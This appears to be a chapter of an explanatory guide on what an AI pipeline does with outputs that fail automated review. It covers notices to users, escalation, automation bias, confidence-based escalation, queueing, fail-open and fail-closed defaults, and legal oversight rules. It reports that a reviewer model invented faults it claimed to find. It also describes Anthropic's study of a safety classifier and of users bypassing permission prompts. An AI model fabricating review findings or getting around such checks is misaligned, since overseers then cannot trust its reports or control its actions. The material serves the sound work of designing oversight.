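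The terminal status should record why there was no output. In Aletheia's results for FirstProof, "no output" covers both runs that reported no solution and runs that exceeded the time limit. ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because calls to OpenAI's service kept timing out. An item that timed out is worth rerunning unchanged, but one that the reviewer rejected four times needs a different model, more information or a person. If both are marked "withheld", the company has to read each one to tell them apart.

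The reviewer's complaints may need checking too. Shao and colleagues noticed that a reviewer could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults it reported. They trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults were real and used it to improve the reviewer. The second model's average rating of the reviewer's explanations then rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the reviewer's scores stayed just as accurate. An employee who opens a withheld letter should therefore start with the complaint but check whether it is right.

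A newer generator can sometimes solve items that an older one could not. Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but failed the sixth problem. By January 2026, a newer version could solve it, although the problem had been public for six months and may have influenced the model's training. After each upgrade, the letter company can run a sample of its queue through the new generator to see how many letters now pass. An employee should read some of those that pass, because the reviewer may have approved a few by luck. Many of the letters will be out of date, but the results will still show whether the upgrade helped where improvement was most needed.

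### Tell the user plainly

The person who asked for the output should hear promptly that it isn't coming. A suitable notice from the letter company might read:

> We haven't replied to your refund request because we couldn't prepare a reply that passed our checks. We have not yet decided whether to pay the refund. If you need an answer this week, you can call the number below.

The notice states what happened, rules out a likely misunderstanding and gives the customer something to do. It doesn't promise that somebody will be in touch, because no one is assigned to the queue. The company should write the text in advance, because if a model composes a new explanation each time, the company is sending an output that no reviewer has approved. The program should also send the notice through a separate channel, with a separate status, so that later stages don't count it as a finished letter.

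A notice should describe the pipeline's limits without implying that the request is impossible or has been denied. A reader could easily take "No solution found" to mean that no solution exists, when the agent only ran out of attempts. Similarly, a customer may read "we were unable to process your refund" as a refusal.

A good notice can also change which option is cheapest. If it prevented enough customer calls to cut the cost of a withheld letter from $20 to $10, withholding would cost less than escalating, which costs $11.20. The company can measure the notice's effect on calls by sending it to a random half of the affected customers for two weeks and comparing how many customers in each half call.

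### Count what is withheld, and from whom

The simplest figure to watch is the number of items withheld each day. If the letter company's rate stayed at 12.5% and letters failed independently, the daily count would usually be within about 20 of 125, and a count above 155 would be very unlikely by chance. A jump like that could come from a change in the generator, the reviewer or the requests. A sudden fall needs the same attention, because the reviewer may have become too lenient.

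The company should then break the total down. The table continues the invented example, in which refund refusals are a tenth of all letters.

| Kind of letter | Letters a day | Withheld | Share withheld | Good letters withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund refusals | 100 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| All other letters | 900 | 75 | 8% | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 12.5% | 45 |

Overall coverage is 87.5%, but half of the customers due a refusal hear nothing. More than half of the good letters the company withholds are refusals. Experts have to estimate the number of good letters in each row by reading a sample from the queue, as in the audit of the reviewer.

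The same breakdown can show whether withholding affects some groups of customers more than others. A reviewer may reject more letters to people who wrote in a second language or whose circumstances are unusual. The company should count people as well as letters, because a customer with a complicated case may have one letter after another withheld while the daily total looks normal. If one group has much lower coverage, the company can look for a common reason for rejection in the queue and correct the reviewer's criteria or the generator's instructions.

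The records should also include what the withheld items cost to produce. On the second round of FirstProof, ProofCouncil spent $951 on Problem 4, more than on any other problem, and the referees rejected the result. It solved Problem 1 for $49. A pipeline that withholds its hardest items will often have spent the most on them. If the company divides its model costs only by the number of letters it sends, it will see the cost per letter rise but not that the money went on letters it withheld.

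## Escalate to a person who can decide

Escalating the company's unresolved letters was the cheapest option, assuming that an employee catches 90% of the bad ones. If an employee catches only 15%, escalating costs more than shipping or withholding them. A builder therefore needs to know how well people catch bad output, and in one large recent test their catch rate was only about 15%.

### One dangerous command among many

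Anthropic ran the test before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's commands one at a time. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm.

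The testers refused that command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked it 937 times (89%). Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after answering 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout.

A person can still be useful as a second check if they catch what the classifier misses. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

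The test has three limits. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake had no consequences for them. Anthropic was judging its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The test used single commands in the middle of other work, which is a different task from reading a finished letter.

People seem to review finished documents more carefully than single commands. In ordinary use of Claude Code, users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude submits. Neither figure measures accuracy, because most commands are probably safe and a user may reject a plan just to change direction. Still, an unresolved letter is more like a plan than a command, since the employee receives a complete text and knows that something about it is disputed. That is a reason to expect a catch rate above 13.6%, but it doesn't show that the company will reach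 90%.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. An employee at the letter company makes an error of commission if they stop a good letter because the reviewer rejected it. They make an error of omission if they correct the date the reviewer flagged but miss a false promise in the next paragraph.

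AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold after seeing its advice. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and introduced one in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make these new errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

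People may also approve a bad output because rejecting it takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If approving a letter takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, the company is encouraging approval.

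The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine that did used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Employees who know the refund policy and will have to answer the customer's complaint may therefore be less prone to automation bias than paid online workers.

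*Alert fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many warnings, most of them unimportant. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% fits this pattern. Claude Code's users also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

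The letter company has an advantage over a stream of permission prompts because 64% of its unresolved letters are bad, so its employees see real faults all day. They should approve only about 36% of escalated letters unchanged, and an employee who approves 80% is probably not reading them.

### Let the reviewer decide only when it is confident

People can give each case more attention if they receive fewer cases. In *selective escalation*, an automated judge decides the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose the confidence threshold so that the judge keeps a promised rate of agreement with people:

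```
P(judge agrees with people, given that it decides) ≥ 1 − α
```

Here α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement. The method needs a calibration set of cases that people have already judged, which had 500 cases in most of the paper's tests. It starts with a very high threshold, at which the judge decides only the cases it is most confident about, and counts how often people disagree with the judge. From that count it calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, allowing for the size of the sample. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit rises above α.

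The judge in these tests chose the better of two texts. Models overstated their confidence when asked directly, so Jung and colleagues had the judge imitate up to five people, each represented by a few sample judgements, and averaged the results. A cheap model went first, and a stronger one took over if the first model's confidence was too low. If the strongest model's confidence was also too low, no model decided.

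When GPT-4 had to judge every case from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. When set to guarantee 85% agreement, the method decided 63% of the cases and reached that level in 91% of 1,000 random trials. A simpler rule, which accepted any GPT-4 verdict with a confidence of at least 85%, decided 95% of the cases but reached 85% agreement in only 0.1% of trials. The cases the method declined were also harder for people, who agreed with one another less often on them.

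Later work has extended the method in three directions. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) asks the judge about each pair in both orders and counts disagreement between the two answers as uncertainty. With an allowed error rate of 10%, the actual rate was 9.7% to 9.9%. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, which is weaker than one that holds for at least nine sets in ten.

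The second extension gives an unsure judge more evidence before it calls a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge searches the web and tries again with a second threshold. On one set of factual questions, with an allowed error rate of 20%, this raised the share of cases a small model could decide from 7% to 82%. With an allowed error rate of 5%, the same model decided 12% of cases on an easier set of questions and none on a harder one, leaving the rest to people.

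The third deals with a choice among many texts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that confidence became a poor guide to agreement as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 20. Their judge draws up a shortlist, then either picks one text from it or declines to choose. If the shortlist includes the best text 95% of the time and the choice from it is right 95% of the time, the overall guarantee is about 90%, because the two chances multiply.

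The letter company could use selective escalation for the 15 letters a day that the reviewer approves in the last round, 30% of which are bad. To guarantee with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the automatically accepted approvals are wrong, the company would need to audit at least 59 letters above the threshold and find no mistakes, or at least 93 and find one. The audited letters must come from the last round, because the guarantee holds only for cases like those in the calibration set. The guarantee is also an average across letters, so it could hold even if the reviewer got most refund letters wrong.

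These methods determine which cases reach a person but not how well the person handles them. Badshah and colleagues set aside the cases their judge declined, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested combining AI and human ratings in *Human-AI Complementarity*. In fact-checking AI output, using the AI's confidence to choose between its rating and the person's was more accurate than relying on either alone.

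### Send the cases a person can improve

Reviewing the riskiest cases first is not always the best use of a person's time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, built a set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and compared two ways of choosing 144 to review. The first ranked answers by their risk of being wrong. The second multiplied that risk by the harm an error would do and by how easily somebody could correct it. Almost all the answers chosen by each method were wrong, but the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of those chosen by the second method and only 43 of those chosen by the first.

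The experiment used artificial errors and no human reviewers. It gave no credit for stopping an answer that nobody could correct, and the second queue left more of the severe errors unread. An employee at the letter company can stop a letter without knowing how to fix it, so severe faults should still go in the queue even if they are hard to fix.

The company can rank its letters by how much money a review saves per minute. The saving is the cost of the cheapest exit that doesn't involve a person, minus the expected loss from faults the person misses. The table uses the company's earlier costs and invented reading times.

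| Complaint | Cheapest exit without a person | Loss from missed faults | Saving | Minutes | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong appointment date | $20.00 (withhold) | $4.20 | $15.80 | 3 | $5.27 |
| Disputed refund | $20.00 (withhold) | $3.20 | $16.80 | 12 | $1.40 |
| Stiff tone | $2.00 (ship) | $0.20 | $1.80 | 3 | $0.60 |
| Another customer's details | $20.00 (withhold) | $100.00 | None | – | – |

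A minute of an employee's time costs about 67 cents, so the complaint about tone isn't worth a review. The company should still withhold the letter that contains another customer's details. If time is short, employees should read the letters with wrong dates first.

Programmers already make similar choices about their agents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which Anthropic published to promote auto mode, describes a prototype at the self-driving company Nuro that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every action by hand when the agent can change live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

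### How long a letter waits

Two employees who each spend six hours a day on reviews can handle 60 letters a day at 12 minutes each. If 125 arrive each day, the queue would grow by 65 a day. If the company prepared each case better and cut the average review to five minutes, the same two employees could handle 144 letters a day, and the 125 arriving would fill 87% of their review time.

Letters still have to wait, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check AI output:

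```
average wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × s
```

In this formula, *u* is the share of capacity in use, *s* is the average time per review, and *v* measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). For simplicity, we can treat the two employees as one who works twice as fast, which makes *s* 2.5 minutes. If *v* is 1, a common assumption, the average wait is about 16 minutes. Including the review itself, a decision takes about 19 minutes on average.

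| Letters a day | Share of capacity | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 8 minutes |
| 125 | 87% | 19 minutes |
| 137.5 (10% more) | 95% | 55 minutes |
| 140 | 97% | 90 minutes |
| 144 | 100% | Grows without end |

A 10% rise in cases nearly triples the time. If the company's employees also checked all 15 letters approved in the last round, they would have 140 cases a day and the average time would be an hour and a half. That is a good reason to let the reviewer decide some of them.

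Treating two people as one fast worker is an approximation, since each employee needs five minutes for a letter even when no other letters are waiting. The exact formula for two people gives about 20 minutes instead of 19, and 57 instead of 55. All these figures are long-run averages in working time and assume letters arrive at random through the day. If the pipeline runs overnight and delivers all 125 letters at nine in the morning, the average is more than two and a half hours.

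The wait is longer when review times vary. If nine letters in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 32, the average review is still five minutes, but the average time to a decision rises from 19 minutes to about 37.

Missed faults can also create more work. If employees miss eight of the 80 bad letters a day, and each leads to a complaint that takes them 15 minutes to handle, they have two more hours of work a day. Reviews already take 625 of their 720 available minutes, so they would fall further behind every day.

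Bartolucci and Vivo's model also implies that people facing a long queue should check only the drafts that seem riskiest, and spend less time on each, if they want to keep total delays down. This result was calculated, not observed in people at work, but it suggests that a longer queue can increase both the delay and the share of bad letters that get through.

To prevent this, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on human review time, such as 100 hours a week for a team. The cap should apply to time actually spent. If the company instead sets a quota of 144 letters because it expects each to take five minutes, and they take six, its employees have 14.4 hours of work to do in 12 and will probably rush. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that, when the load is too high, the system slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more people. The company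 also needs a rule for letters that nobody reaches in time.

### What the person should see

An escalated case should begin with a question that the employee can answer. "Please review this letter" leaves them to find the dispute for themselves. Here is an invented case:

| Part of the case | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Question | Should we refund this customer's $45 cancellation fee? |
| Draft | The letter, with the sentence about the refund highlighted |
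| Open objection | The policy allows refunds for 30 days, and the customer cancelled after 34. |
| Generator's reply | A colleague promised the refund on 3 May. |
| Evidence | The policy paragraph and the colleague's note, both quoted with links |
| Deadline | The customer expects an answer by 4 p.m. today. |

The reviewer has applied the policy correctly, and the generator has found a promise that the policy doesn't mention. Another revision can't settle whether the company should keep that promise. An employee who didn't see the generator's reply would probably agree with the reviewer and refuse the refund. But the reply is only a claim, so the employee needs to see the note itself.

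Showing people the evidence is safer than showing them a verdict. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, people relied too much on an AI assistant that displayed its label, confidence and explanation, while showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system had passed to people because the model's confidence was low. The model was right on only 46 of them. Seeing its suggested answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on those 46. On the 76 it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and people adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

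One remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's recommendation, which reduces over-reliance according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. The company can use the procedure from its audit, where experts judge each letter before they see the reviewer's complaints. If the queue contains only rejected letters, employees will soon learn this, so hiding the verdict will only partly work. Mixing in some approved letters makes the verdict harder to guess but uses up reviewing capacity.

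This procedure also takes longer, so the company shouldn't use it for every letter. If the objection is that a date doesn't match the booking system, the employee can check it in seconds, so hiding it wastes time. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easy compared with doing the task alone. The company should show easily checked objections at once and hide the verdict at first when the decision depends on judgement, such as whether an apology is adequate.

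The full history should be available but out of the way. podcast-pipeline's *MVP-1 creator/reviewer loop*, the documentation of a program that writes podcast titles and descriptions, shows how to keep it. When the loop reaches its limit, the program records the outcome "needs_human" with the reason "iteration_limit" and saves each draft with its review. If the reviewer flags a draft for a person in an early round, however, the program records the flag and keeps revising. In a case like the refund, it would take less work to stop and ask a person straight away.

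### What the person may do

If an employee can only accept or reject a letter that has one wrong word, they must either send the mistake or start another round of revision. The employee should be able to edit the letter, approve it as it stands, refuse to send anything, or change the criteria.

Editing is often quickest, but people also make mistakes, so the program should rerun its factual checks on names, dates and amounts after an edit. It shouldn't ask the reviewer to approve the letter again, because the reviewer could then overrule the person who was supposed to settle the dispute. An approval should have its own status, such as "approved_by_person", with the employee's name and reason. An employee who refuses the letter should specify what to tell the customer.

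The program also has to keep the person's decision in later runs. Podcast-pipeline locks a final decision so that a later run can't change it. If somebody has already selected a title and the reviewer approves a different one, the program turns that approval into a request for changes. Without such a lock, an overnight rerun could replace the letter that an employee had just corrected.

Correcting a criterion can save more work than deciding any single case. The company's reviewer rejects 25 good letters refusing refunds each day. If an employee notices that one badly worded criterion causes all 25 rejections, correcting it would cut the queue from 125 letters to 100 and the average time to a decision from 19 minutes to 8. But the new wording applies to every future letter, including bad ones, so the company should test it on its audited letters first and have a second person approve it.

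*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds the authority to stop an agent or reverse what it has done. If an employee finds the same false promise in five letters, they should be able to pause the whole batch, including letters the reviewer has approved. Hundreds more could go out while they wait for a manager.

### When two readers disagree

Breast screening has long had a way to escalate disputed cases. In *double reading*, two specialists, called readers, each examine a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If they disagree about whether to call the woman back for more tests, the case can go to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decides. In several recent studies, an AI system replaced the second reader, so the arbitrators had to settle disagreements between a person and a machine.

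*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used the records of 50,000 women from two British centres. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. After arbitration, one reader plus the AI system did no worse than two readers, within a margin of five percentage points. The arbitrators removed many false alarms raised by the AI system. They also overruled it on some women whose cancer was found later, between screening rounds or at the next one. People will sometimes overrule a machine that is right, so the company should also count how often its employees approve bad letters that the reviewer rejected.

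Arbitration can use up some of the time automation saves. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, using AI as the second reader reduced ordinary human readings from 249,916 to 133,943 but raised arbitration readings from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time fell by 32%, counting each arbitration as five ordinary readings. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations based on old records may underestimate the number of disputes in practice.

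The timing of the AI result also differs from that in the usual software design. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each image without the AI result and saw it only at the consensus meeting, where a programme director joined them. A case also went to the meeting if the AI system gave it the highest risk score, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

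The generator wrote the letter, so it and its reviewer are not like two independent readers. The company could get closer to double reading by having a second reviewer read the 125 unresolved letters and escalating only those on which the two reviewers disagree. In the earlier example with independent errors, the second reviewer approved about 59 letters, so employees would receive those and the company would withhold the other 66, nearly all of them bad. But if the second reviewer shared many of the first one's mistakes and rejected half of the good letters, the company would withhold about 22 good letters a day without any employee reading them. Two employees can handle all 125, so a second reviewer is worth considering only when they are short of time.

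### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. The company that builds the system is responsible for some of these measures, and the organisation that uses it is responsible for others.

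Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a camera in a public place. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026, the original date according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the law, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028. These rules would not normally cover letters that confirm appointments, but they could cover a pipeline that decides who gets a loan.

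Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that a person must catch. A company could give its employees every power on the list and teach them about automation bias, and they might still miss most of the bad letters.

### Plant letters with known faults

The company can measure its employees' catch rate by putting letters with known faults into the queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends such tests, partly because they keep people engaged and maintain their skills. If the company plants two bad letters a day, it has 50 results after five working weeks. If employees catch 45 of them, the estimated rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%. Even 79% is above 62.5%, the rate at which escalating becomes cheaper than withholding when a review costs $8.

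Some planted letters should contain a fault that the reviewer's objection doesn't mention, to measure errors of omission. The company should also plant good letters with a wrong objection, to see whether employees are willing to overrule the reviewer. The testers in Anthropic's study did much worse after 50 prompts, so the company should spread the tests over the day. It should also compare results from busy and quiet days. Employees should know that some letters are tests but not which ones, and the mailing program must block every planted letter whatever the employee decides.

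## Set the default for cases nobody decides

An escalated letter can go unanswered because the employee is ill, the queue is too long, or two people each assume that the other is dealing with it. The company can pass the letter to a supervisor, but the supervisor, and anyone else the company adds, may fail to answer too. Whatever happens to the letter when nobody answers is the *default*, and a pipeline has one even if nobody wrote it down. For example, the company has withheld a letter if it sits in a queue until it is out of date, and has shipped it if a cleanup program releases old items.

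A system is *fail-open* if it lets things through when its check reaches no decision, and *fail-closed* if it blocks them. Tanveer's mathematics experiment was fail-open because it treated empty reviews as approvals. Claude Code's classifier is fail-closed because an unreadable response blocks the action. When the reviewer is a person with a deadline, these defaults are called *approval on silence* and *refusal on silence*.

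### Fail-safe defaults

The usual argument for failing closed comes from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the principle of *fail-safe defaults*, credited there to E. Glaser. A system should deny access to everyone except the people it specifically permits. If it instead admits everyone except the people on a list, anyone the designer forgot to list gets in. The mailing program follows the principle if it sends a letter only when the status is exactly "approved".

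People also notice a wrong refusal sooner than a wrong approval. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that normal use doesn't reveal an unwanted way into a system, because ordinary users don't try it. Somebody who is wrongly locked out usually complains the same day. This argument is weaker for letters, because a customer who never gets a letter may not know it existed, while one who gets the wrong appointment date will complain. A pipeline that withholds by default therefore has to count the letters it withholds.

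Failing closed also carries a security risk. Saltzer and Schroeder list unauthorised denial of use as a security violation, alongside leaking and altering information. An attacker who can crash the letter company's reviewer stops all the company's letters if the reviewer fails closed, or gets every letter sent unchecked if it fails open.

Blocking is the dangerous choice when the output is a warning. Suppose a hospital's pipeline drafts a message that a patient's blood test shows a life-threatening result, and the reviewer rejects the draft because a reference number is missing. A nurse who received the imperfect message could phone the laboratory, but wouldn't know to if the pipeline blocked it. Blocking can also do harm partway through a job. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases, stopping it halfway may be worse than finishing or undoing the move.

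The default can depend on who would receive the output. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people out in an emergency but doesn't let anyone in from outside. Similarly, the hospital's pipeline could release an unapproved warning to staff but withhold it from patients.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day rule

The United States once approved new medicines by default. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and its application took effect 60 days after filing unless the government acted. The government could extend that to as many as 180 days, or refuse the application after offering the company a hearing.

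In September 1960, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned an application for thalidomide to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the month before. Thalidomide was a German sedative that doctors abroad also prescribed for morning sickness. In an FDA oral history, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors gave her this application because she was new and they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. She also said that a drug gained approval automatically "if we forgot" the deadline. The agency reminded reviewers on the fifty-ninth day because it feared that somebody would be "asleep at the switch", which she understood had happened once.

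Kelsey thought that many of the doctors' reports in the application were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed it with her also had doubts. They could stop the clock by declaring the application incomplete, but had to give specific reasons. According to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), the clock restarted several times because Kelsey kept asking for more evidence.

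The first 60 days would have ended in early November 1960. On 31 December, the *British Medical Journal* published a letter linking thalidomide to painful nerve damage, which Kelsey read early the next year. Reports of severe birth defects followed in 1961, and thousands of children in Europe were affected. If the three reviewers had done nothing, the drug would have gone on sale before they saw any of this evidence.

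Thalidomide was never approved through silence, because Kelsey objected in time each time. The case shows how much the default rule relied on one reviewer's attention, but not how often it let bad drugs through. It also led to a change in the law. Clarke recounts in *50 Years Ago* that Senator Estes Kefauver had called for stricter rules two years earlier with little support, and that thalidomide revived the bill.

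The US Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* prohibited the sale of a new drug without an approval in effect. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless both sides agreed to take longer. Congress reversed the default but kept a deadline, so the agency still had to answer. The amendments also required evidence that drugs work, so nobody can credit later improvements in drug safety to the new default alone. Refusing by default also harms patients who go without a good drug while it awaits approval, and they are harder to identify than patients whom a bad drug injures.

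### Approval on silence in European services law

Approval on silence still exists where a mistake is easier to correct. The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 applies it to business permits. An authority must publish a time limit for its decision, and if it doesn't answer in time, the applicant has the permit. Countries can make a different rule to protect an overriding public interest, such as public health, or other people's legitimate interests.

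The directive also protects the authority against accidental approvals. The period starts only when the applicant has supplied every document, and the authority may extend it once if it gives reasons before the original period ends. The authority must tell applicants at the start that silence will count as approval.

This default is more reasonable for a shop than for a sedative because an authority can inspect a business after it opens and withdraw the permit if it no longer meets the conditions. Approval on silence also protects the applicant from the authority's delay. For the same reasons, the case for shipping an AI pipeline's output when nobody decides is stronger if somebody can correct the output later, and if the person waiting cannot speed up the decision.

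The limit of one extension is worth copying. An employee may need a fact from another department before deciding on a letter, and the program should allow extra time for that. But if every question resets the deadline, the letter can stay undecided for weeks without the default applying.

### Decisions made just before a deadline

A deadline can also affect the decisions that people do make. Since 1992, the FDA has had target dates for its reviews under agreements with drug companies, whose fees pay for much of the work. If the FDA misses a target, the drug isn't automatically approved, so these dates put pressure on reviewers without changing the default.

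In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had a 14% chance of a severe safety problem, compared with 3% for other drugs. A severe problem meant that the FDA later gave the drug its strongest warning or that the drug left the market. After the FDA pointed out mistakes, Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but replied that the FDA's records had also missed many, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few can change them noticeably.

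The dispute continued after the correction. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that those approvals again had more safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that this analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer. Difficulty is one plausible confounder, because a drug with a doubtful record takes longer to review and would tend to reach the deadline and have safety problems later even if nobody hurried. The same confounder applies to letters that the reviewer approves in the last round.

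Calendar dates are a somewhat better test, because they don't depend on how difficult a drug is. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), Cohen, Gurun and Li found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. Regulators may still choose which drugs to finish before a holiday, so this doesn't prove that haste causes harm, but it makes difficulty alone a less convincing explanation.

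In a brief for the Cato Institute, a think tank, Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly or putting some approvals from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review. The letter company could hold any non-urgent letter that an employee approves in the last 15 minutes before a time limit and have somebody else read it the next morning. It can also place some of its planted letters near the limit to see whether employees catch fewer faults then.

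### How a default changes what people do

A default affects how people run the pipeline even before any item reaches it. Suppose the company sends every unresolved letter and judges the team that runs the pipeline by how many letters it sends and what they cost. The team then has no reason to satisfy the reviewer, and it can save $37 a day by cutting all three rounds of revision, which total 740 revisions at 5 cents each. But the company would then send 400 rejected first drafts a day, instead of 125 letters that are still rejected after three revisions.

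Blocking every unresolved letter creates the opposite pressure. Half of the refund refusals get blocked, so an obvious solution for the manager responsible for them is to exempt refusals from review. That would release 25 good letters a day along with 25 bad ones. Correcting the badly worded criterion would release the good letters and still stop most of the bad ones, but it takes more work.

The default also affects how employees behave. If the default is approval, an employee can approve a letter by ignoring it, without leaving a name on the record. If the default is refusal, an employee who dislikes refusing customers can let the letter expire instead. The program should record both outcomes as "no decision" so that they don't look like considered judgements.

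Many Claude Code users avoid checks that interrupt them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 62% of users had either used the setting that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share of command-line users with their own rules for skipping prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of those rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which in practice allows almost anything.

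Avoiding the prompts was common, but these figures don't measure how much protection people gave up. The 62% includes both users who turned off every prompt and users who may have clicked "don't ask again" once, for a harmless command. A few heavy users could account for much of the quarter of interactive sessions that began in bypass mode. Some people may have bypassed the prompts in a disposable test environment, where that is reasonable. Anthropic did compare harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It gave no such figure for bypass mode.

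The figures also come from a check that required approval for many routine commands, whereas the letter company's reviewer rejects one letter in eight. People may have less reason to avoid a check that rarely interrupts them. Anthropic says the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass checks altogether. The classifier still blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

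A builder can allow exceptions without letting them disable the check. Auto mode ignores any user-written rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. At the letter company, an exception could cover a single criterion, carry the name of the person who granted it and expire after a week.

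### Write the default down

The company should choose a default for each class of item before the first one expires. The table shows a possible set.

| Class of item | Time limit | If nobody decides | Who answers for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter | 4 p.m. the same day | Withhold it and send the standard notice | Head of customer service |
| Letter cancelling tomorrow's appointment | 30 minutes | Send it | Appointments manager |
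| Letter promising more than $200 | Noon the next working day | Withhold it and send the standard notice | Finance manager |
| Draft for a colleague | One hour | Deliver it with the reviewer's objections | The colleague who asked for it |

The time limit should expire while the default is still useful. For example, a notice at 4 p.m. that the company has no answer yet helps if the customer can still phone that day. The limit should also be long enough that the default rarely applies. With 125 letters a day and two employees, the average time to a decision was 19 minutes, and under the same queueing assumptions only about one letter a week would take more than two hours. The program should send a reminder well before the limit, because a warning on day 59 of 60 leaves little time to read the file.

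The person who answers for the outcome needs the authority to add staff or change the default. An employee whose queue has overflowed can do neither. The company should also name a deputy to act when that person is absent. The 1962 drug law did this for the immediate suspension of an approved drug that poses an imminent hazard. It gave that power to the responsible cabinet secretary or, in the secretary's absence, the acting secretary, and prohibited them from delegating it.

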